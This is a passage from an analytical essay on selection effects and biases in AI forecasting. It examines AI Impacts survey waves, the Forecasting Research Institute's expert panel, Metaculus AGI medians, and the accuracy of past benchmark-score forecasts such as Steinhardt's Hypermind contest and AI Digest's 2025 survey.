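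Company profits fit this explanation. Return on equity, which is profit relative to shareholders' investment, was higher for companies that analysts had newly added than for those they already followed. It was lower for companies they dropped, and lower still for companies that no analyst in the sample covered. Analysts were also slower to publish bad news. The median time between upgrades of a stock was 98 days, compared with 127 days between downgrades.

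Sun and Liu (2010), in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*, used the same data to test whether dropping a company conveys anything beyond the analyst's final rating. They compared dropped companies with companies that had the same rating but kept their coverage. The dropped companies had worse earnings afterwards, even when their final rating was "Strong Buy". The evidence from share prices was mixed.

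A technology forecaster may go quiet for the same reason. Suppose ten engineers are each building a different machine. Five get good news and move their dates two years earlier, and five get bad news that should move theirs two years later. If all of the first five announce their revisions but only two of the others do, the seven public revisions average

(5 × −2 + 2 × 2) ÷ 7 ≈ −0.9 years

The true average is zero, so the engineers appear to have been too pessimistic at first. Withholding bad news can therefore hide optimism in the revisions, while withholding late dates makes the first forecasts look more optimistic than they were. This selection can affect even efficient forecasters, because the choice to publish depends on the revision itself. An analyst could still detect the hidden optimism by keeping the three silent engineers' last dates and comparing them with the outcomes.

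### Which forecasts people remember

Later compilers usually find the forecasts that someone had a reason to repeat. For example, there are many lists of Musk's missed deadlines but none of the car executives who declined to give a date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) covers five famous cases, including the original Dartmouth conference on AI and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field. These are useful for studying how people argue about AI, but they can't show how often forecasters predict dates that are too early.

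Forecasts that fail or succeed spectacularly are the ones that tend to become famous. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 40 were much too early, 20 about right and 40 much too late. A writer who collects missed deadlines might find half of the early forecasts but only a tenth of the rest. Her sample would have 20 early, 2 right and 4 late, making 77% of it too early. A writer who collects visionaries might find half of the correct forecasts and a tenth of the others, which gives 4 early, 10 right and 4 late. He would find no bias and a lot of skill. A list that mixes famous failures and successes could lean either way, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

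Some famous failed forecasts were too pessimistic. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said of a ten-person plane, "There will never be a bigger plane built." A collection of such remarks would make engineers seem too pessimistic.

A commenter on jessicata's list in *2025 in AI predictions* found it more interesting than the predictions on a betting site, perhaps because the list was hand-picked. But a compiler who chooses forecasts for their interest will probably leave out most of the dull ones, which may have been more accurate.

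### Picking the earliest date

The bias from picking the lower of two unbiased cost estimates, as with the weapons contractors, also affects dates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this kind of bias its name.

Suppose three reactor designs would each take 20 years to build, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 years. If a funder picks the design with the shortest estimate, that estimate will be too short by an average of 3.4 years, or 0.85 standard deviations. With thirty designs, the average shortfall is about 8 years, so the chosen design would typically have an estimate of 12 years but take 20. A journalist who asks thirty experts for a date and prints only the earliest introduces the same bias.

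The effect is smaller if some designs really are faster, but it doesn't disappear quickly. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's correction to their 2007 paper, which first gave 0.22. The chooser still picks the best option 73% of the time. The decision isn't bad, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains, but using the winning estimate as a forecast is a mistake.

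The result is consistent with the law of iterated expectations, although a commenter on that post was puzzled by an apparent contradiction. The law applies to a forecaster's true expected value, which already allows for the possibility that a very short estimate is partly luck, whereas the funder has only raw estimates.

Smith and Winkler propose making this allowance with Bayesian shrinkage, as in a hierarchical model. If real building times also vary between designs with a standard deviation of 4 years, the funder should halve each estimate's distance from the average. But to find that average, she needs the estimates for the losing designs or good data on similar projects, and people seldom keep estimates for machines that nobody built.

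### Remedies

Members of a fixed panel give a date in every round, not only when they have something striking to say. Researchers can also tell whether a change in the average comes from revised forecasts or from new members. But a panel of AGI researchers still includes only people who chose to study AGI, and members whose forecasts turned out badly may leave.

Organizers can require panel members to answer if they want to stay on the panel. They then get an entry even from a member who hasn't changed her mind or doesn't want to admit that she has. Some members will repeat their old number to save time, which an analyst may mistake for slow updating. Others will resign. Sun and Liu's results suggest that departures contain information, so organizers should record when members left and their last forecasts.

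Archived snapshots protect against unannounced edits and deletions. If someone takes them on a regular schedule, they also preserve dull forecasts that later compilers would overlook. Snapshots can't recover a date that nobody published, and a schedule that covers only well-known forecasters still selects for fame, but when the snapshots are taken rather than when the forecasts are compiled.

Compilers can also set their inclusion rules before they see the results. In *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that released the MIRI collection, Armstrong asked readers who wanted to estimate their own median dates to fix their criteria in advance and work from a copy without his estimates. Good rules would cover how to treat repeated predictions and surveys, and would require compilers to record a forecast like "no AI by 2029" as a lower limit. Such rules limit the compiler's discretion, but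 they can't account for views that forecasters never wrote down.

If the analyst knows how many forecasts are missing, she can calculate worst-case bounds. Suppose 60 of 100 panel members answer, and 45 of them give dates before 2045. If all 40 missing members expect AGI in 2045 or later, the true share with dates before 2045 is 45%. If they all expect it before 2045, the share is 85%. These bounds require no assumption about why people didn't answer, but here they are too wide to show whether a majority expects AGI before 2045. With half the forecasts missing, as in the invented field, the bounds on the median run from the earliest published date to the latest. Analysts usually can't calculate such bounds for voluntary statements, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

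Selection models give a narrower answer by estimating the dates and the chance of publication together. They work best when something affects who answers but not what people believe. For example, organizers could send extra reminders to a random half of the panel. Suppose 40% of people answer without the extra reminders, with a mean AGI date of 2039, and 60% answer with them, with a mean of 2041. If the reminders only added respondents, the additional 20% must have a mean date of 2045, which suggests that reluctant people expect AGI later.

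The remaining 40% may expect it later still, but this is an assumption made by extending the pattern. Without the reminders, the model would depend even more on assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The published dates in the invented field fit a normal curve centred on 2045 with its later half missing, but they fit a skewed distribution with a mean of 2033 and nobody missing equally well.

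## Repeated surveys and forecasting platforms on AGI dates

AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It asked authors at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Over those eight years, the median date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2061 to 2042. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for one definition of AGI moved later by 16 months between August 2025 and July 2026. Neither event has happened, so analysts can only study how the forecasts were revised.

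### Four waves of researchers

| Answers collected | Respondents | Median date, all tasks | Wait | Median date, all occupations | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | – | – |
| Mid-2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

AI Impacts published its report on the latest wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The table's two dates for that wave come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The earlier dates come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after improving its code and data cleaning. The table leaves out a 2019 survey by another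 team because, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains, that team reworded many of the questions.

The task question is about when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question is about when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about when this will be feasible, not when employers will adopt it.

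Each respondent gives three points on a curve of probability over time. Half of them estimate how many years it will take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of arrival within fixed periods, which for the task question are 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points and average the resulting curves. The published median is the year when the average probability reaches 50%.

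The published median is the year by which the respondents' average probability of arrival reaches 50%, so it can differ from the date a typical respondent would give. Suppose three people put the chance of arrival by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the published median is 2047. If the third person raises her figure to 35%, the average rises to 60% and the published date moves earlier, although the person in the middle hasn't changed his mind.

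AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six venues in 2023 to take the latest wave of its survey. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In the previous wave, most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring. But with so many people missing, worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. If half of the respondents expect high-level machine intelligence before some year, the share of all invited researchers who do could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

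The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. They belong in a revision history under December 2024, before the respondents had seen any AI model from 2025 or 2026. Dating the 2042 forecast to September 2026 would wrongly imply that it took later news into account.

### How much the wording matters

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 wave and reported the raw answers. Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was only 30% for arrival within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The fitted curves reach 50% at 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

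The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger still and hard to explain, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Only the task question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have forecast adoption, despite instructions not to.

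| Change | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|
| Occupations instead of tasks, 2023 | 69 years later |
| Asking for probabilities instead of years, 2023 | 17 years later |
| Adamczewski's combined analysis instead of tasks alone, 2023 | 26 years later |
| A different fitted curve, 2023 | Hardly any |
| 2022 wave to 2023 wave, tasks | 13 years earlier |
| 2023 wave to 2024 wave, tasks | 5 years earlier |

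Each wording effect is larger than either recent revision. But AI Impacts used both wordings and both formats in each wave, so the revisions aren't an artifact of wording. The wording also seems to multiply the wait instead of adding a fixed number of years. In all three waves with both figures, the wait for occupations was about four times the wait for tasks. Between 2022 and 2023 the wait fell by 37% for tasks and 35% for occupations, and by the next wave it had fallen by a further 25% and 20%, respectively. Proportional changes in the wait are therefore a better measure of revision here than changes in years, which would make the occupation forecasts look far more volatile than the task forecasts.

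The change in the early part of the distribution is less clear. On the averaged curves, the date for a 10% chance of automating all occupations was later in 2023 than in 2016. But the date based on median answers moved slightly earlier, from 2066 in the first wave to 2063 in the third. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, reported a median answer of 50 years for a 10% chance, while the median in 2023 was 40 years among people who named years.

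The choice of fitted curve mattered very little. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and some fits are very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98% for the same period. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the average barely changed. He thinks this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable.

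He also took the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean, which narrows the combined distribution but barely changes the 50% date for each question. His headline date of 2073 is later than 2047 almost entirely because he pooled the task and occupation answers with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
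| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for occupations where the paper has 2116.)

Pooling the questions is reasonable if they describe the same event, but less so if respondents understood them as different events. Adamczewski's practical reason for pooling is that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do. Of twenty works he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date from at least one of the questions, and six of those gave only the task date. Anyone who learned about the survey from its citations would therefore think that AI researchers expected full automation much sooner than half of their answers suggest.

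A looser definition of AGI again brings the date closer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, which defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of those polled, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so the median answer is three to five years. The poll is small and nearly two years more recent than the last AI Impacts wave, so the definition can't account for the whole difference from 2042. But if a fifth of researchers think AGI already exists, researchers will also disagree about when to close the record of forecasts.

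### Why the waves are not one forecaster's revisions

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each wave of its survey, so the 2016 and 2024 respondents are mostly different people. The argument that an unbiased forecaster's revisions average zero applies to one person who keeps her old information and adds to it. Suppose that academics expect AGI in 2050, researchers at AI companies expect it in 2035, and nobody changes their mind. If company researchers fall from 40% of the sample to 20%, the average date still moves from 2044 to 2047.

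Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. If those company researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, their absence may have pushed the later waves towards later dates, and opinion within the field may have moved even further than the published medians did.

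Other changes in the sample look too small to explain the 13-year move in 2023. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six that year, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest. Even if the sample had gone from including none of these respondents in 2022 to including only them in 2023, the date would have moved by roughly 11 years. The format of the question can't explain the move either. In 2023, even the half of the sample given the format that produced later dates put even odds 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole sample in 2022.

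News is a better explanation for the 2023 shift. That year's survey came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which researchers all over the world saw. Between 2016 and 2022, by contrast, the median moved only one year earlier. Even that small change means researchers were slightly encouraged, because six years without AGI arriving would normally push the median later.

If a single forecaster had published these four dates, her revisions would be −1, −13 and −5 years. All three move the date earlier, as correcting an earlier pessimism would, but three out of three gives p = 0.25 on a sign test, and the last two may be responses to the same burst of progress. She might also have reacted slowly to the news of 2023 and finished catching up in 2024. AI Impacts could separate changes of mind from changes in the sample by inviting some of the same people to every wave and reporting their answers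 separately.

### Milestones with nearer dates

The 2023 wave also asked about 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. Forecast errors on these tasks should be measurable long before the AGI question is settled. Researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. They put six tasks more than ten years away.

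| Task | Wait from 2023 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 years | 2035 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 years | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new home | 17 years | 2040 |
| Research and write such a paper | 19 years | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 years | 2045 |
| Solve long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years | 2050 |

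The last date is three years later than the median forecast for machines that do every task better than people. The two forecasts may be compatible, since human mathematicians rarely solve such problems either, but it is more likely that different people answered the two questions without comparing them.

These forecasts are hard to score. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it wanted to. A public demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date, and the task may have become feasible a year or more earlier. The definition also doesn't specify who decides whether a task is feasible. AI Impacts repeated every task from the 2016 survey, including any it thought AI had already done.

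The survey's method always gives too late a date for a task that AI can already do, because it fits a gamma distribution that puts all its probability after the date of the survey. Language models could write simple Python code, one of the older milestones, before the 2023 wave, so that wave's forecast for the task was too late. This error is weak evidence of pessimism, since the fitted curve would have put the median date in the future even if every respondent had known that AI could already do the task.

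As with the engineer's machines, an analyst should leave out the other early arrivals until their forecast dates have passed, because late arrivals can't enter the sample before then.

Of the 32 shorter-range tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 waves, 21 had their forecasts move earlier and 11 had them move later, and the average date moved one year earlier. A sign test that treats the tasks as independent gives p = 0.11. The excitement of 2023 changed forecasts for AGI by many more years than forecasts for folding laundry or writing songs, partly because the AGI dates were further away and could move earlier by more years.

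### A panel of the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a survey closer to what the analyst needs because the same people answer repeatedly, so researchers can calculate each member's revisions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the general public, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions), and experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists.

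The panel is surveyed monthly, but the subject changes, so its AGI dates aren't revised every month. Recent waves covered robotics, the economy, security and AI research. The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered AGI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

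The condition makes these dates earlier than ordinary medians. An expert with an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and a conditional median of 2050 gives only 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, to arrival by 2050. She reaches 50% at the date when the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If she spreads the later half of her conditional distribution evenly between 2050 and 2100, that happens in about 2062. (This treats the two medians as one person's views, though they may come from different experts.)

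Revisions to a conditional date can mislead. If an expert lowered her probability that AGI arrives before 2100 from 80% to 60%, but kept 2050 as her median date conditional on arrival before 2100, she would have become much more sceptical without changing the published date. An analyst therefore has to record both the probability and the conditional median in every survey wave.

The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is easier in one respect than AI Impacts' task question, which includes physical work. Yet even with the condition, the experts' date is eight years later than 2042. They may think that beating the best professionals is much harder than beating ordinary workers, or that most of the panel will be slow to agree that AI has done so. The institute also surveyed different people, including economists,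 so we can't tell from the gap whether anyone revised their forecast.

Analysts will be able to measure the panel's accuracy as its near-term questions resolve. For example, Portfolio reports that experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median is 10%. Analysts who compare waves will still need the exact wording of each question. The announcement *Introducing LEAP* says that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030, and a reader argues in the comments that this seriously misreports the result.

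### One date moves on Metaculus, another hardly does

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community median. In an August 2025 copy of the site, the median date for "weakly general AI" was April 2027. In a July 2026 copy, with about 1,800 forecasters, it was August 2028, so the date had moved about 1.5 days later for every day that passed. The median for the "first general AI system", a more demanding question, was October 2032 in the second copy, only slightly later than in the first.

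Time passing without AGI pushes median forecasts later even if nothing else changes, and here an analyst can estimate by how much. When a period passes without AGI, a forecaster should remove the probability p she had given it and rescale the rest. Her new median is the date that was at the (1 + p)/2 quantile of her old distribution. If she had given the period a 20% chance, her median moves to her old 60th percentile.

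In August 2025 the two medians were about 20 months and seven years away. The table shows how far the next 11 months without AGI would have moved each median, assuming the community's distribution for each wait was lognormal.

| Standard deviation of the log wait | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 months later | Less than a month later |
| 1.4 | About 17 months later | Almost a year later |
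| Actual change | 16 months later | Slightly later |

Non-arrival explains only about a third of the change in the first date under the narrower distribution, and all of it under the wider one. But under the wider distribution, the second date should have moved by almost a year. That distribution also implies a 10% chance, as of August 2025, that weakly general AI would arrive within about three months, which seems high. So non-arrival probably explains only part of the change, unless the community was much less certain about the nearer event than about the further one. Metaculus's full distributions from August 2025 would allow an exact calculation.

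New forecasters are another possible cause. People can join a Metaculus question at any time, and if those who joined in 2026 were more sceptical than the existing forecasters, the median would have moved later without anyone revising a forecast. Forecasters who never came back would have kept the median earlier, because their old dates still counted. Comparing only people who made or reaffirmed a forecast near both dates would separate these effects from real revisions.

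The resolution rules could also affect the forecast dates. Metaculus settles the question about weakly general AI with a fixed list of tests that a single system has to pass. If forecasters came to believe that AI could pass them all, but that no company would bother to enter one system for every test, their dates would depend on when somebody runs the tests, and could move later even while AI improves quickly. This would explain why the nearer date moved more, though the same problem would probably affect the more demanding question eventually. An analyst could check by asking the same forecasters when AI will be able to pass the tests and when Metaculus will declare that it has.

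Or the forecasters may have been disappointed by AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AGI dates later in the autumn of 2025, when Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. But disappointment about AI in general should have pushed back the forecast date for the first general AI system as well, and other forecasters moved their dates earlier during 2026. Two copies of the site also can't show what happened between them. The community median might have risen past August 2028 over the winter and then moved partway back, as Kokotajlo's did.

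The researchers moved to earlier dates and the Metaculus community to a later one, but they did so at different times, so the two changes don't contradict each other. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, eight months before the first Metaculus copy. The expected waits also differed greatly. Eleven months without an arrival was more than half of the community's 20-month wait for weakly general AI, but would be only 5% of the researchers' 18-year wait. To compare the changes fairly, an analyst would need Metaculus medians from October 2023 and December 2024, when the researchers answered, and would have to express both changes as a proportion of the wait.

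## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores

Nobody can yet say whether the AGI dates from surveys and platforms are too early or too late, but forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked much sooner. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and forecasters typically predict the best score that any system will have reached by the end of the year. The outcome is a number, and one contest can cover several benchmarks. When people forecast dates, events that arrive early enter the record before those that arrive late. Forecasts of scores avoid this problem because every question resolves on a known day.

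For scores, a positive error means pessimism, because AI did better than forecast.

### Measuring errors on a bounded scale

A forecast of 14% is 19 points too low if the result is 33%. A forecast of 80% is also 19 points too low if the result is 99%, but in that case the AI system made only a twentieth of the mistakes the forecaster expected. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low.

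The usual remedy is the logit, or log-odds, which stretches both ends of the scale:

logit error = ln(result/(1 − result)) − ln(forecast/(1 − forecast))

For a forecast of 14% and an actual score of 33%, the difference in log-odds is −0.71 + 1.82, or 1.1, so the odds of solving a problem were about three times as high as forecast. For a forecast of 80% and an actual score of 99%, the difference is 3.2.

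Logits can exaggerate small differences between scores near 0% or 100%. The difference between 98% and 99% is 0.7 logits, but it may mean nothing on a test with a few wrong answer keys. A score of zero has no logit. It is safer to report both logits and raw scores. The sign test gives the same result with either, because converting scores to logits doesn't change their order.

### Steinhardt's contest

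In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform whose forecasters earn money for accuracy. They predicted the best score on each benchmark at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and the recognition of images altered to fool the system.

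| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error (points) | Error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.2 |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Hypermind limited how wide an interval people could enter, but that can't fully explain the misses. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score with no such limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. The Hypermind forecasters had expected 52% on MATH in June 2025, so AI almost reached that score three years early.

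The MATH result also shows how sensitive the error of a forecast for a fixed day can be to timing. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, and Google published it on the day the questions came due. The previous best score was about 7%. If the paper had appeared one day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and an analyst would have recorded optimism. For a forecast of the date when AI would pass 50%, the same delay would have changed the error by only one day.

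Having many forecasters did not add much evidence either. One participant reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he missed badly on two of the 2022 questions and still came 70th out of 146, because the crowd had missed badly too.

### Whether the forecasters revised enough

One underestimate of progress may be bad luck, so the next year's forecasts are more informative. In summer 2022, after the first results were known, several groups forecast the June 2023 scores. Steinhardt (2023) compared these groups in *AI forecasting two years in*. He was one of the forecasters and, like others, had been surprised by the first results.

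The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus community did slightly better than he did. Both he and the community had therefore corrected by about the right amount. In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters had expected a MATH score of only 21% for the same day.

Hypermind's own forecasters corrected their forecasts enough on MATH but not on MMLU, where the result was again far above their range. Their median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5% in July 2022, when Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing advances would give 74.2%. In the comments, one participant suggests that Hypermind's display of current scores may have held down the forecasts of less informed people. Another reader wonders whether old forecasts that were never updated still counted. The first participant also skipped the MMLU question in both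 contests he entered, because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. If others in his position did the same, the MMLU forecasts excluded some of the best-informed participants.

Steinhardt had published the reasoning behind his forecasts, so he could check both. Most of the improvements he listed happened, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. Two good forecasts are too few to show lasting skill, though getting most of the reasons right is some further evidence of it.

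The forecasts from 2021 looked worse as time went on. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus users for the best score by 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52% for June 2025, so if the two contests' rules were similar, their forecast was too low by at least 43 points, or 2.8 logits. The Metaculus page shows a community forecast of 95%, but this appears to be the closing value, from a time when people could look up the score.

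### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity. The tournament also included some short-range questions, and the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions are now known. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

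| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the specialists were both too pessimistic, the superforecasters more so. Some superforecasters seem to have started with old information. According to Steinhardt, their first forecasts of MATH for 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50%. They raised these forecasts later in the tournament, but probably not enough. Scores should exceed an accurate 95th percentile only 5% of the time, but in August 2023 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the specialists'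 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000. So the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, and a correction that improved their AI forecasts would have made their climate forecasts worse.

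Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such rules handle well.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Some earlier evidence suggests instead that forecasters were too optimistic about AI progress. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a project for Rethink Priorities, Dillon (2021) used the community's forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life. The community expected 17.5 of 41 developments to happen by the dates in the questions, and 11 did. If the community's probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening was 2.5%. Using the more cautious probabilities at the community's 25th percentile raised that chance to 25%.

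On the 16 questions with numerical answers, eight results implied faster progress than expected and eight implied slower progress, so the forecasts did not lean either way. Only two results fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been, so the forecasters were badly overconfident.

Six of the seven resolved date questions had resolved early, but another 34 were still open, and any long-range question that resolves soon after it opens must resolve early. Dillon therefore looked at the 11 date questions that the community had given at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. The community's probabilities implied that about six or more would have resolved. Only four had, though arguably a fifth should have.

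Some of these forecasts missed for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. On one question, nobody seemed to have tried to improve the score. On another, a system met the technical requirements, but its makers hadn't submitted the work to a journal as the rules required. Dillon called the evidence for optimism weak.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) helps to explain why Dillon's results disagree with Steinhardt's. Prieto analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament with cash prizes and noted where each outcome fell in the community's forecast distribution. The community had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of papers on AI topics. These errors cancelled out when the questions were pooled, so the outcomes were spread evenly, as they should be for an unbiased forecaster.

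A Metaculus user could therefore be too pessimistic about AI benchmark scores while being too optimistic about almost all the other quantities forecast. Prieto doubts that all of those other quantities are informative about AI. One of them was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

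In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its record on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical questions about AI. It scored the yes-or-no forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The community scored 0.207, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This is evidence of some skill, but the score can't show whether forecasters tended to expect progress too early or too late. If half of a set of events happen, a forecaster who gives each a 70% chance and one who gives each a 30% chance both score 0.29. The reviewers said that too few questions had resolved since Dillon's study to tell whether his conclusion still held.

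### A year that forecasters got roughly right

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers of 421 people. The table shows the respondents' median forecasts for the best score on each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Forecast | Result | Error (points) | Error (logits) |
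|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.5 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.0 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.6 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | – | – |

RE-Bench has a different scale, on which 1 is a standard set by human experts. Four of the five errors are positive, but two of those are very small. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time, almost exactly the intended rate.

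The forecasters did worst on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Many of those who explained their forecasts thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on it, for fear of extra scrutiny. They were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, so this error may not mean that they underestimated the systems.

The accurate median forecast for FrontierMath also combines two opposite errors. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still submitting forecasts, and the record jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. Forecasters who had seen the announcement slightly over-reacted, unlike Hypermind's forecasters on MMLU. However, the 25% was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI, whose measurements settled the question, never measured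 more than 18.7% for o3, so part of the over-reaction may have come from relying on a reported score that was too high.

The respondents weren't typical of AI researchers. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. AI Impacts asked its respondents about the same thing at about the same time, and their median answer was 2042. AI Digest's survey therefore shows that a group that expected AGI early could forecast a year of benchmark scores well, but it doesn't show that AI researchers in general could have done so.

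### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was less accurate on its first test for 2026. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competition programming problems, and no model had solved any of the hard ones when the benchmark came out in 2025. In November and December 2025, the institute asked the panel to forecast the best score on these hard problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Because the forecasts were for the best score, the 2026 result can't fall below 33%, so the median forecast for that year was at least 19 percentage points too low.

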